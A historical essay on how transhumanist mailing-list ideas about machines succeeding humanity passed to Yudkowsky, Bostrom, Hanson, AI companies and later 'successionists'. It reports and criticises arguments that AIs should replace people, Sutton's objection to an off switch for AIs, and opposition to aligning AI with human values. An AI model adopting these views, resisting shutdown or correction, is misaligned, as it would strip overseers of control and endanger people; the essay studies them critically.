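Yudkowsky thought a single mistake could bring about what Bostrom expected from ages of competition. In his 2008 blog debate with Hanson, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he described what he took to be the default outcome. Researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it changes. It then becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its goals, so whatever values it has at that point are fixed.

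The following January, Yudkowsky (2009) claimed in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals reliably inherit human morals and "metamorals" in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use when they revise their morals.

His main example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except this one. It would find the best experience it could and replay it forever, so nothing new would happen, even though every moment might be as good as a moment can be.

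Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* that an intelligent mind need not feel anything like human boredom. It would have to try new things to avoid missing better options, but it could do that without the feeling. To take an invented example, a diner with 10,000 dinners ahead of him could sample 100 restaurants, choose the best and eat there the other 9,900 times. If he cares only about the quality of each meal, that may be an excellent plan. People also want variety for its own sake, even when it no longer helps them find anything better. Yudkowsky thought evolution had happened to make us this way and that most possible minds would be like the diner.

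Yudkowsky gave two more cases. In one, a mind has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it enjoys the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In the other, a machine makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them, a case close to Bostrom's uninhabited society. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't quite know whether the second was possible.

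None of this requires successors to resemble us. Yudkowsky said he hoped for a galaxy full of strange beings who pursue pleasures he couldn't share and trade goods he couldn't imagine. He asked that these beings be sentient and enjoy their lives, that their experiences vary and connect with something outside their own heads, and that they learn, discover and choose freely. He did not ask that they have human bodies or that the human species survive. He expected such a civilisation to arise only if somebody who wanted it steered towards it, and letting go of "the steering wheel" to leave a universe full of paperclips.

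In 1998 Yudkowsky dismissed human desires because evolution had produced them. He later concluded that, although he still thought these desires were an accident, nothing else in the universe would supply them if people lost them.

Yudkowsky also did not think that the first powerful AI had to be a successor. In the 2008 debate he imagined programmers who understood consciousness well enough to build an AI that was not a person. They could hardly excuse a bad outcome by saying that humanity had "passed on the torch", because they would have created nobody to take it. Moravec had treated the machines as children from the start, whereas Yudkowsky thought that making children was a separate decision that people should make on purpose.

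*Value is Fragile* states its conclusion more than it argues for it, and Yudkowsky said that a full defence would take readers back through 75% of his posts. His example of a mind without boredom is persuasive partly because that mind controls everything. A galaxy shared by many such minds, each stuck on a different experience, would still have some variety. He also said that not every missing value would be fatal, but did not explain how to tell which ones would be.

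Hanson commented that he had read all the posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. If blind evolution produced such values once, perhaps other processes would produce something worthwhile too. Yudkowsky answered that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so they are bound to find it fortunate. That explains why we approve of our own origins, but not how often a different path would lead to minds we would also admire, which is what Hanson needed to know.

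### Hanson: every generation has lost this argument

Hanson thought the fear had little to do with AI. In 2012 he replied to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who had warned that machines might destroy what people value simply because nobody had programmed them to preserve it. In the reply, which *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reprints in full, Hanson quoted their warning but replaced "machines" with "descendants". The altered warning still makes sense, and it sounds like a familiar complaint about younger generations.

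Hanson reasoned from long-term trends. Human power over the world has grown at an increasing rate, and values have changed faster whenever power grew faster. People also live at least as long as they used to. Each person therefore sees more change in a lifetime, and shares the world for longer with younger people who are more powerful and want different things. Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. He expected the conflict between generations to get worse whether the descendants were machines or "biological meat".

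He used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would slow progress until they could fix their descendants' values. He doubted their plan could work, because either every team building AI would have to agree on the right values or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He also found the plan repellent, just as most people are repelled when parents raise a child who can't question what they taught. Still, he conceded that it belonged among the possible responses.

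The fastest drift Hanson described involves human minds. *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded his 1994 article into a detailed forecast of a society of "ems", his later word for uploads. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that such an economy would double roughly every month, compared with about every fifteen years for ours, and that a typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human. In one year, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold and a typical em would experience about a thousand years. During a human's ten-year retirement, that em would experience about 10,000 years, roughly the time since people began to farm.

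The ems are a useful test of the other two arguments. The first ems have all the human values, including boredom, so *Value is Fragile* gives no reason to object to them, and someone who fears only that engineers will write the wrong goals can welcome them. But ems also copy themselves freely and compete hard, so Bostrom's worry about what competition does to goals applies in full.

Hanson later went further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an article for Quillette. He credited the phrase "mind children" to Moravec and Minsky and argued that future AIs will be "literally our descendants". He defined a person's "genes" as whatever in them shapes their own and their descendants' behaviour, and said that for at least ten thousand years most of this has been culture. In his view, people are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, love, art, law and liberty, and those AIs will pass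 them on to the AIs they help to build. He therefore called fearing AIs for being strange "a huge evolutionary mistake", because natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants.

Hanson compared the fear to a proposal that nobody should ever leave Earth, in case people in space one day outnumber those at home and kill them. That would be a silly reason to ban spaceflight, because it rests on a mere possibility. If there were good evidence that the first colonists would attack, waiting would be sensible. The analogy works only for readers who, like Hanson, already think the danger from AI is remote.

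### How much drift is too much

Hanson is right that values have changed a great deal, and few people today wish their ancestors had prevented it. But it doesn't follow that every further change is acceptable. His appeal to natural selection doesn't help because, as Bostrom argued about the plague, what evolution favours isn't necessarily worth having.

"Descendant" is also a broad word. According to a rebuttal posted with the 2012 comment, one could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child without owing it a child's freedom. Hanson's answer in 2023 was that AIs inherit our culture. But if they reliably inherit love, laughter and liberty, they meet Yudkowsky's condition and he would not object to them. If they don't, they are not descendants even by Hanson's definition. Much of the quarrel therefore depends on the factual question of whether the methods people use to build AIs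 pass these things on.

The same rebuttal applies to the charge of brainwashing. If one way of building an AI produces a friendly mind and an easier way produces a hostile one, a builder who chooses the easier way shapes a mind just as much as one who chooses the harder way. The comparison with parents is misleading here because a child is born with its own nature, while an AI has only what its makers and its training give it.

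Hanson's own history of values suggests that human drift has had limits. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a debate in which Hanson told the researcher Katja Grace that farming had pushed people away from the values of foragers, and that wealth has since let them drift part of the way back. People now accept hierarchy and obedience at work, but prefer travel, art and democracy in the rest of their lives. If the effects of thousands of years of farming faded that easily, farming probably altered human nature without replacing it. Foragers and farmers alike felt pain, got bored and loved their children. Nothing comparable to this shared nature would pull an AI's values back.

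An AI also differs from an ordinary younger generation, which rarely has both the power and the wish to exterminate its parents. Hanson thought law could deal with this danger. In 2009 he compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible pensioner looks for prosperous neighbours who respect property, and doesn't much care how they would answer a survey about their values. A response on LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, accepts this for neighbours but argues that an AI could offer much more. Trading with the world economy is good, but it would be far better if the world economy's "most heartfelt wish" were to please you. Bostrom's 2004 paper raises the harder objection that the strong may rob the weak or rewrite the laws, and that even if they don't, property law doesn't protect the parts of the universe that nobody owns yet.

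In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's accusation of bias in three steps. First, people fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to create a less valuable world. Second, neither expectation is true. Third, the extra fear is therefore partiality towards our own group. As Carlsmith says, the argument depends entirely on the second step, and Hanson supports that step mostly with past trends.

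The accusation is fair against anyone who would accept a bleak future from humans but not from machines. It does not fit Bostrom, whose uninhabited society begins with human uploads making sensible choices. If human values would also drift until nothing worthwhile was left, that is a reason to worry about both kinds of descendant, and it does not make the machines' future any better. But holding this view consistently means accepting the singleton, and Hanson's distrust of concentrated power is a good reason to hesitate before doing so.

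Grace offered a way to tell which changes are worth resisting. She enjoys broccoli, and she also likes eating foods that she enjoys. She wouldn't mind if her descendants preferred some other vegetable, but she would mind if they stopped caring whether they liked their food. When Hanson asked for an example that worried her, she suggested AIs that just want to make a profit, and he pointed out that people already want profit. However, people usually want profit in order to buy something else.

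## From the lists to institutes and AI companies, 2000–2016

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson took the lists' arguments to a wider public, and two of them ran institutes that needed money. Through those institutes, a few former subscribers met the people who founded and financed DeepMind and OpenAI. These meetings do not by themselves prove influence. A link is documented if a participant or a record shows that a person, money or an argument passed from one group to the other, and probable if there is good evidence of contact but not of its effect. If two people just held similar views, the link is classed as a resemblance.

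### Institutes, summits and blogs

The Singularity Institute began with one main donor and Yudkowsky's plans. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began supporting it in the mid-2000s and eventually gave it well over a million dollars. In May 2006 the institute and Stanford University held the first Singularity Summit. The speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More and Hofstadter, who had brought Joy and Moravec together at Stanford six years earlier.

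The summits ran until 2012. The institute then sold them to Singularity University, a training organisation started by Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) interprets the university as an attempt to bring the singularity closer. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had once planned to write a superintelligence, but now concentrated on the mathematics of how an AI could rewrite itself while keeping its goals.

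It isn't clear what Thiel hoped to get for his money. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) describes an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but said he would rather keep his own body than become a computer program. That puts him closer to More's view than to Moravec's, though an interview from 2025 is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2006.

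Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg, another veteran of the Extropians list, soon joined him there. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, counts the institute among the organisations that transhumanists created to make academics and policymakers take their ideas seriously. The institute began sponsoring the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Hanson and Yudkowsky were the blog's main writers and held their 2008 debate there. Yudkowsky's posts from the blog became the core of LessWrong, the web forum he started in 2009. Its readers came to call themselves rationalists.

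The links between the lists and the institutes are documented, because the same people moved from one to the other. By 2006 Yudkowsky no longer trusted a superintelligence to work out what was right, and Bostrom never had. A newcomer introduced to superintelligence by either of them would mostly have learned why it might be a disaster.

### Legg, Hassabis and Thiel's chessboard

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, is the clearest case of someone who moved from this circle to a large AI company. Around 2000 he worked for Goertzel's start-up Webmind, which was trying to build a thinking machine. When Goertzel later wanted a title for a book about such machines, Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", now the usual name for AI with the full range of human abilities. Legg finished a doctorate on machine superintelligence in 2008, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch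 gave him a $10,000 prize for his research.

He met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, at University College London. In 2010 they both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. They were looking for money when few investors cared about AI. In *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times report by Metz, Weise and colleagues, Hassabis recalls spending a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and there was a chessboard in the living room when he arrived at a cocktail party at Thiel's house. Yudkowsky made the introduction. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon invested £1.4 million, making Thiel DeepMind's first major investor.

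Yudkowsky therefore helped finance a company that was trying to build what he feared. DeepMind's founders saw no contradiction in this. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, told the Times that the goal was to reduce the dangers without stopping the technology. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered disease close behind. There is good evidence that Thiel's money and Legg himself came to DeepMind through the institute's circle, but no evidence that the founders thought machines should replace people.

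Hassabis met Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX, through the same circle. They met in 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and later had lunch at SpaceX's factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, that Musk was silent for almost a minute, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

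Den Otter and Yudkowsky had a similar argument about a refuge on Mars in 1999, but nothing suggests that Hassabis knew of it. Yudkowsky and Legg are more likely to have influenced his general view of the danger, since he knew them both, though he may have formed it before he met them.

Musk also took up Bostrom's work. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. When he sued OpenAI, his lawyers wrote in the *Complaint* (2024) that Joy and the physicist Stephen Hawking had raised the same concerns before him, and quoted Joy's warning that "the future doesn't need us". Joy had based that warning on Kurzweil and Moravec. The lawyers' reference to Joy doesn't show that Musk had read him by 2012.

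### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had been friends with Elon Musk for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at his house. They fell out over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Their dispute has become the best-known argument about replacement outside the lists, and most of the account comes from Musk's side.

In Isaacson's version, Musk and Page argued at Musk's birthday party in California's Napa Valley in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, AI might make humans irrelevant or even extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since this would be the next stage of evolution. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this was sentimental nonsense, and asked why consciousness would be worth less in a machine. He called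 Musk a "specist", meaning someone biased in favour of their own species, and Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

Metz and colleagues also place the quarrel at a birthday party in Napa, but date it to July 2015, when Musk turned 44. They interviewed more than 80 people, including two guests from the party. In their account, Musk and Page sat by a fire pit after dinner while other guests gathered to listen. Page, who has a condition affecting his vocal cords, described his utopia in a whisper. He said humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case humanity was doomed. Page then called him a "specieist", an insult Musk later described as "the last straw".

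Business Insider pointed out that the two dates conflict. The evidence favours 2015. *AI Valley* (Rivlin, 2025) also dates the argument to the summer of 2015, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk himself gave that year in court in April 2026. The 2024 complaint gives 2013, but its account of the quarrel follows Isaacson's almost word for word, so it is hardly independent evidence. There may also have been more than one quarrel, since Isaacson says that Musk raised the subject with Page almost obsessively.

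Something like the exchange almost certainly took place. Besides the two guests' accounts, there is one by the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017), long before anyone went to court, that he had heard Page and Musk argue in these terms. How far Page went is much less certain. Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as the AI survived (Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* has the fullest quotation). In the Times report, Page expects people to merge with machines, which would transform them, and to compete with other minds, which might end badly for them, but he doesn't say he would accept everyone's death. None of these accounts quotes Page on the argument, and Musk told the most extreme version while he was suing a company he had helped to found.

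### Whether an insult created OpenAI

According to Roytburg, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an oft-told story. The emails in Musk's own case make his account hard to accept as it stands.

The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes a message that Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". On 24 June Altman sent a detailed proposal for a laboratory, and Musk agreed to it. If Page insulted Musk at a party in July, the insult came after this agreement.

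If the quarrel with Page happened in 2013, it could have come first, but Musk had a more immediate reason to act. At the end of that year he learned that Google was about to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, another founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on a call in an upstairs closet trying to persuade Hassabis not to sell to Google. In the later complaint, Musk's lawyers go from the DeepMind sale to Altman's approach without mentioning Page's insult. Page's attitude probably made Musk more determined to keep Google from controlling AI, but the sale would have given him a reason to act anyway.

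Accounts also differ on what ended the friendship between Musk and Page. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Fortune (2023) says the real break came when Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google for OpenAI, and Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after that. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk was suing out of "sour grapes" after losing a struggle for control of the company.

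A few months before he wrote to Musk, Altman published two blog posts about the dangers of superhuman AI, in which he praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. It is therefore well documented that the institutes' warnings reached OpenAI's founders. Altman's argument for going ahead resembles Merkle's at Stanford in 2000, that the right people should develop a dangerous technology before anyone worse does. But people have used that argument about many weapons, and Altman could easily have thought of it himself.

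### Where Page's view came from

In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, the philosopher Émile Torres groups Page with Moravec and several later advocates of AI as "pro-extinctionists". Page and Moravec both treat machines as the next step in evolution and expect competition to decide which minds prevail. But Torres doesn't show that Page read Moravec or subscribed to any of the lists. Torres also quotes a sentence as Page's that calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The wording is Tegmark's paraphrase in *Life 3.0*, so even a close match with something Moravec wrote would prove little about his influence on Page.

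The insult seems to come from another source. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it. Moravec instead called people who preferred humans to robots "human chauvinists".

The best candidate for a connection between Page's view and the lists is Kurzweil, whom Google hired in 2012 while Page was chief executive. Kurzweil knew Moravec's work well and had appeared with him at Stanford, and he too expected people to merge with machines. But he had based his forecasts on his own work on computing trends, and his books sold to a public that had never heard of the Extropians. Even if Page took his view from Kurzweil, that wouldn't tie it to the lists. This evidence shows only that Page's view resembled arguments made there.

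The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk, in court, likened AI to a "very smart child", whom parents can't control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and good. He used the comparison to explain why the parents' teaching matters, whereas Moravec had used the same image to argue that parents should be glad to step aside.

### Effective altruism and company staff

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find out how money or effort can do the most good. Many of its members are "longtermists", who think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Gleiberman calls the whole movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism".

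Gleiberman's evidence includes a 2002 fundraising appeal, written years before effective altruism had a name, in which the Singularity Institute asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" The Institute argued that superintelligence could cure disease and end hunger, so paying for it would do more than giving to those causes directly. Aubrey de Grey, who wanted to end ageing, argued in 2006 that a cure would add more healthy years to people's lives than feeding the starving. Bostrom's calculation about delays in settling space gave longtermists one of their main arguments. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote a paper with Bostrom in 2006, three years before he co-founded Giving What We Can, one of the first effective altruist organisations. Ord later wrote in *The Precipice* that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy", a view consistent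 with More's Extropian Principles.

Effective altruism also has a source unrelated to the lists. Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries ought to give much more to prevent deaths from poverty, and Giving What We Can began by asking its members to do that. Effective altruism's supporters gave far more to global health than to research on AI. The group concerned with poverty met, partly at Oxford, another group that had come from transhumanism.

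Gleiberman goes further and describes the concern with safety as a tactic by which transhumanists admitted the dangers of their favourite technologies in advance so that critics would have less to attack. Gleiberman cites a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to talk about safety and fairness if they wanted public support. Hughes did give that advice, but the dates don't fit the larger claim, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already worried about safety. Bostrom was arguing for built-in safeguards on the Extropians list in December 1998, and Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Yudkowsky also expected to lose standing when he admitted that he wasn't ready to write code. Talk of safety may still have attracted donors.

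Researchers in this circle later took jobs at AI companies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning their philosophical worries into a technical programme. Amodei was that paper's first author. It set five problems:

- preventing harmful side effects
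- preventing a system from gaming its reward
- supervising a system when human attention is scarce
- letting a system explore safely
- keeping it reliable in situations unlike its training

Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces combine two of these problems, since the machine games its reward in a situation that its training never covered. Amodei and his co-authors mentioned the fear of superintelligence in their introduction, but thought that people could study accidents without invoking it. Their examples concerned a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. An engineer could work on all five problems without taking a view on whether machines should replace humanity.

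Metz and colleagues describe Amodei as a researcher with ties to effective altruism who was there when OpenAI began. He led its work on GPT-3, objected to the company's commercial direction after a deal with Microsoft, and left with colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. They write that Anthropic planned to build AI the way effective altruists thought it should be built, under very tight controls. Effective altruism's influence on Anthropic is therefore documented, but any influence from the lists is probable at best, because it would have passed through at least two other groups, each of which had changed the argument.

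One of the few attempts to measure how far these ideas spread is *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), which covers the study of whether AIs deserve moral or legal protection. In its keyword searches, 15 publications mentioned transhumanism (5.6%) and only 7 mentioned effective altruism (2.6%). People associated with effective altruism were much more prominent in a search for "mindcrime", Bostrom's word for the harm a superintelligence might do to minds simulated inside it. They apparently wrote at least half of the 33 items found. Keyword searches miss authors who borrowed an idea without naming its source, but the figures suggest that the lists' successors were one group among many, even in a field close to their interests.

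### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres make the boldest claim about intellectual inheritance. In a 2024 article they treat transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as one "bundle", TESCREAL, named after their initials. (Cosmism here mainly means Goertzel's later philosophy of growth and expansion into space, rather than the side in the war de Garis predicted.) According to the summary in *Whose Safety?* (2026), they argue that these overlapping ideologies belong to a second wave of eugenics and, like Christianity, divide the future into utopia and apocalypse.

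The surviving posts confirm that a small number of people took part in several of these movements and helped to start others. Bostrom posted to the Extropians' list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and supplied the calculations used in longtermism. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians to the Singularitarians and then started the rationalists' forum. Goertzel argued on the lists and employed Legg.

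The link to eugenics is more complicated. Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom sent the Extropians a racist message about intelligence in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. These facts are damning about particular people, and they show that the movement's interest in improving human beings had an ugly side. But early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted the state to decide who should have children, while More's principles forbade imposing changes on others. Torres argues in the 2025 essay that transhumanism is more extreme than eugenics, because eugenicists wanted some humans to dominate others, while transhumanists want a new species to take over. That is a reason to fear transhumanism, but it is not evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics.

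In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the thesis. They objected that it treated people with very different politics as a single movement and left out a long tradition of left-wing enthusiasm for technology. Hughes had a stake in the argument, having spent years trying to build a left-wing transhumanism. The lists' history supports the first objection. Goertzel condemned the Extropians for their lack of compassion, and Yudkowsky excluded den Otter's ambition from the Singularitarian Principles.

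Torres answers this by distinguishing "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no successors. In their view, nearly everyone in the bundle fears only the second kind and disagrees only about which successors to have. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which never mentions human beings, but it describes less well what people wanted. Bostrom argued in 1998 for letting everyone alive survive, and the Extropians expected to become the posthumans themselves. Someone who hopes to change gradually, and to leave others free to stay as they are, doesn't want the same future as someone who would accept a massacre. Torres would reply that the people who stayed behind would end up powerless or dead whatever anyone had hoped. Moravec and Hanson made similar forecasts, so the reply has some force, but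 it is about consequences, and a history of ideas also has to record what people intended.

Apolline Taillandier, who studies the political thought of transhumanism, describes several competing transhumanist visions of the posthuman future. The title of one of her 2021 studies, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, refers to two of them, the Extropians' libertarian hopes and Bostrom's later concern with survival. Gleiberman, who thanks her for comments on a draft, instead treats the later vision as largely a disguise for the earlier one. Taillandier's approach fits the dated posts better because it allows that people may have changed their minds.

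### Older versions of the same ideas

The path from the lists to the institutes and AI companies matters less if people can reach the same ideas without it. Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), written under the username lukeprog. The first entry is an 1863 article by Samuel Butler, who later wrote *Erewhon*. Butler warned that people were creating their own successors and called for "war to the death" against machines. The timeline also includes the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, and a 1966 argument by Cade about superhuman computers and world domination.

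| Idea | Earlier version | Version in or near the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will displace us, so people should give them up | Butler, 1863 | Joy, 2000 |
| A machine that designs better machines will cause an "explosion" | Good, 1959 | Yudkowsky, 1998 |
| Rival states will race to build it, and one authority may end up ruling the world | Cade, 1966 | Vinge, 1998; Bostrom, 2004 |
| Turning it off won't work, so its motives are what matter | Good, 1970 | Bostrom, 1998 |
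| Machines could run a complex society with nobody there to enjoy it | Good, 1970 | Bostrom, 2004 |
| Build it first, then ask it to solve ethics | Good, 1982 | Yudkowsky, 1998 |

Good thought the empty society would be worth exactly zero, which made it better than many past human societies, where most people had lived in misery. Bostrom regarded much the same outcome as a catastrophe because he compared it with the happy lives that might have existed instead.

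The dates in the table don't prove that the later people thought of the idea independently. Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 lecture, and the Extropians read Vinge, so in at least one row the idea is known to have been passed on. But the timeline does show that people didn't need the lists to think that machines might succeed humanity. Anyone who expects machines to become more capable than people will eventually ask what happens to the people, and someone who already sees evolution as progress may well give Page's answer.

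Wei Dai, who had belonged to both the Extropians and SL4, commented that the timeline was probably not worth the time spent on it. Muehlhauser replied that knowing how many people had developed these ideas could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help show how often people reach them independently. He still thought the Extropians had proposed many important new ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public. The lists also brought together people who were thinking about these ideas. In 1970 Good had called for an association to study the consequences of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, twenty years before the Singularity Institute opened.

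## Open support for AI succession and its critics, 2017–2026

Most of the former subscribers who founded or joined institutes did so because they feared what a superintelligence might do. From 2017 onwards, other people argued in public that AI should take humanity's place, even if humans died out as a result. The main supporters of this view don't seem to have come from the lists, but they made many of the same arguments, and one used Moravec's words.

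The view was slow to get a name. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, coined "successionism", and the word spread online in 2024 and 2025. In May 2026 the journalist Sigal Samuel defined it in Vox, in a passage that Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. In Samuel's account, successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir. They think AIs could become morally better than people, so it would be wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values. They also think people should hand the world over to AIs, even if humans go extinct as a result.

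Yudkowsky held almost exactly this position in December 1998, when he told Bostrom that making sure superintelligences were kind would be as immoral as torturing children. The definition leaves out people who want to become machines themselves and those who want machines to govern while humans live on.

### Shiller: extinction as a duty

The philosopher Derek Shiller made the earliest of these arguments in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, an article in the journal Bioethics in 2017. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

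1. People have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so at a comparatively small cost to themselves.
2. They may soon be able to build artificial creatures with any physical and psychological traits they like.
3. Creatures designed in this way could have better lives than humans.
4. Humans would use up resources that could support such creatures.
5. So humans should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet to them.

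Suppose, with invented figures, that the Earth can support ten billion humans or ten billion artificial creatures, and that a human life scores 6 on a welfare scale and an artificial one scores 9. The last humans agree to have no children, which lowers each of their scores by 2 points. This loses 20 billion points once, but every later generation scores 30 billion points more than a human one would have, so the first artificial generation more than makes up for the loss.

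The calculation is this favourable only if the last humans agree to have no children. Many people want children, and a government that had to sterilise or kill them would do far more harm than the small sacrifice in Shiller's first step. The fourth step also depends on there being too little room for both humans and the happier creatures. Bostrom told Yudkowsky in 1998 that the universe could easily spare a little space for some inefficient humans. On that view, people could keep the Earth and build the happier creatures somewhere else.

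Goertzel came close to this argument in 2004, but added choice to his principles to avoid its conclusion. Shiller accepted the conclusion and called it an obligation, which few people on the lists had done. He also assumed that designers could choose a creature's traits. In 2006, Yudkowsky had tried to persuade Hibbard that nobody knew how to do that, and engineers still can't specify in detail the traits of the AI systems they train.

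### Sutton: children without an off switch

Truthdig quotes Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, as calling succession to AI "inevitable" and saying that people should not resist it, though the machines might "displace us from existence". Sutton was quoting that last phrase from a passage in Moravec's *Robot*, which goes on to recommend giving the machines every advantage and then bowing out. Moravec had been writing in this vein since the 1980s. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 essay in which he looks forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Sutton's use of *Robot* documents Moravec's influence on him but not the lists' influence, because he could have read the book without them.

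Sutton explained his views to David A. Price, who called people like him "cheerful apocalyptics" in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. According to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton had asked why an AI that became smarter than people shouldn't also become more powerful if it could. He told Price that AIs are like children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He pointed out that most species eventually die out, and said he could imagine a time when people were no longer the most interesting part of the universe.

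Finney had made the same case to the Extropians in January 2001. Both men were right that DNA is not what matters, but that doesn't address the fear of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who agreed about DNA and still worried that the machines would be worthless or cruel.

The button is a better argument, because it reminds people that an AI might have interests of its own. But no parent has needed a way to stop a child from killing everybody. Parents also rely on teachers, courts and police, who are about as strong as the child will ever be. As for power, nobody proposes putting a country's cleverest citizen in charge of it, and Bostrom reminded the Extropians in 1998 that very intelligent people can be very wicked.

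Sutton brought the argument a professional standing that Finney, a programmer on a mailing list, had lacked. In March 2025, Sutton received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. But his comparison of AI to children fits poorly with his own research, because someone who trains a machine by reward decides what to reward, and so has far more influence over it than a parent has over a child.

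### The effective accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users. One of its founders, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing. The founders argued from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that are better at capturing and using energy, and that life, markets and intelligence all continue this tendency. They concluded that people should stop resisting it and speed it up. In their 2022 statement of principles, they disclaimed any particular loyalty to biology as the basis for intelligence and life.

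The Extropians would have recognised most of this from More's principles. They had also heard the main objection, since O'Regan had told them in 1999 that competition wasn't right just because it was very old. The appeal to physics has the same weakness. A forest fire uses energy far faster than the forest did, and nobody thinks this makes the fire an improvement. The appeal to physics also offers no protection against coercion, which More's principles forbade.

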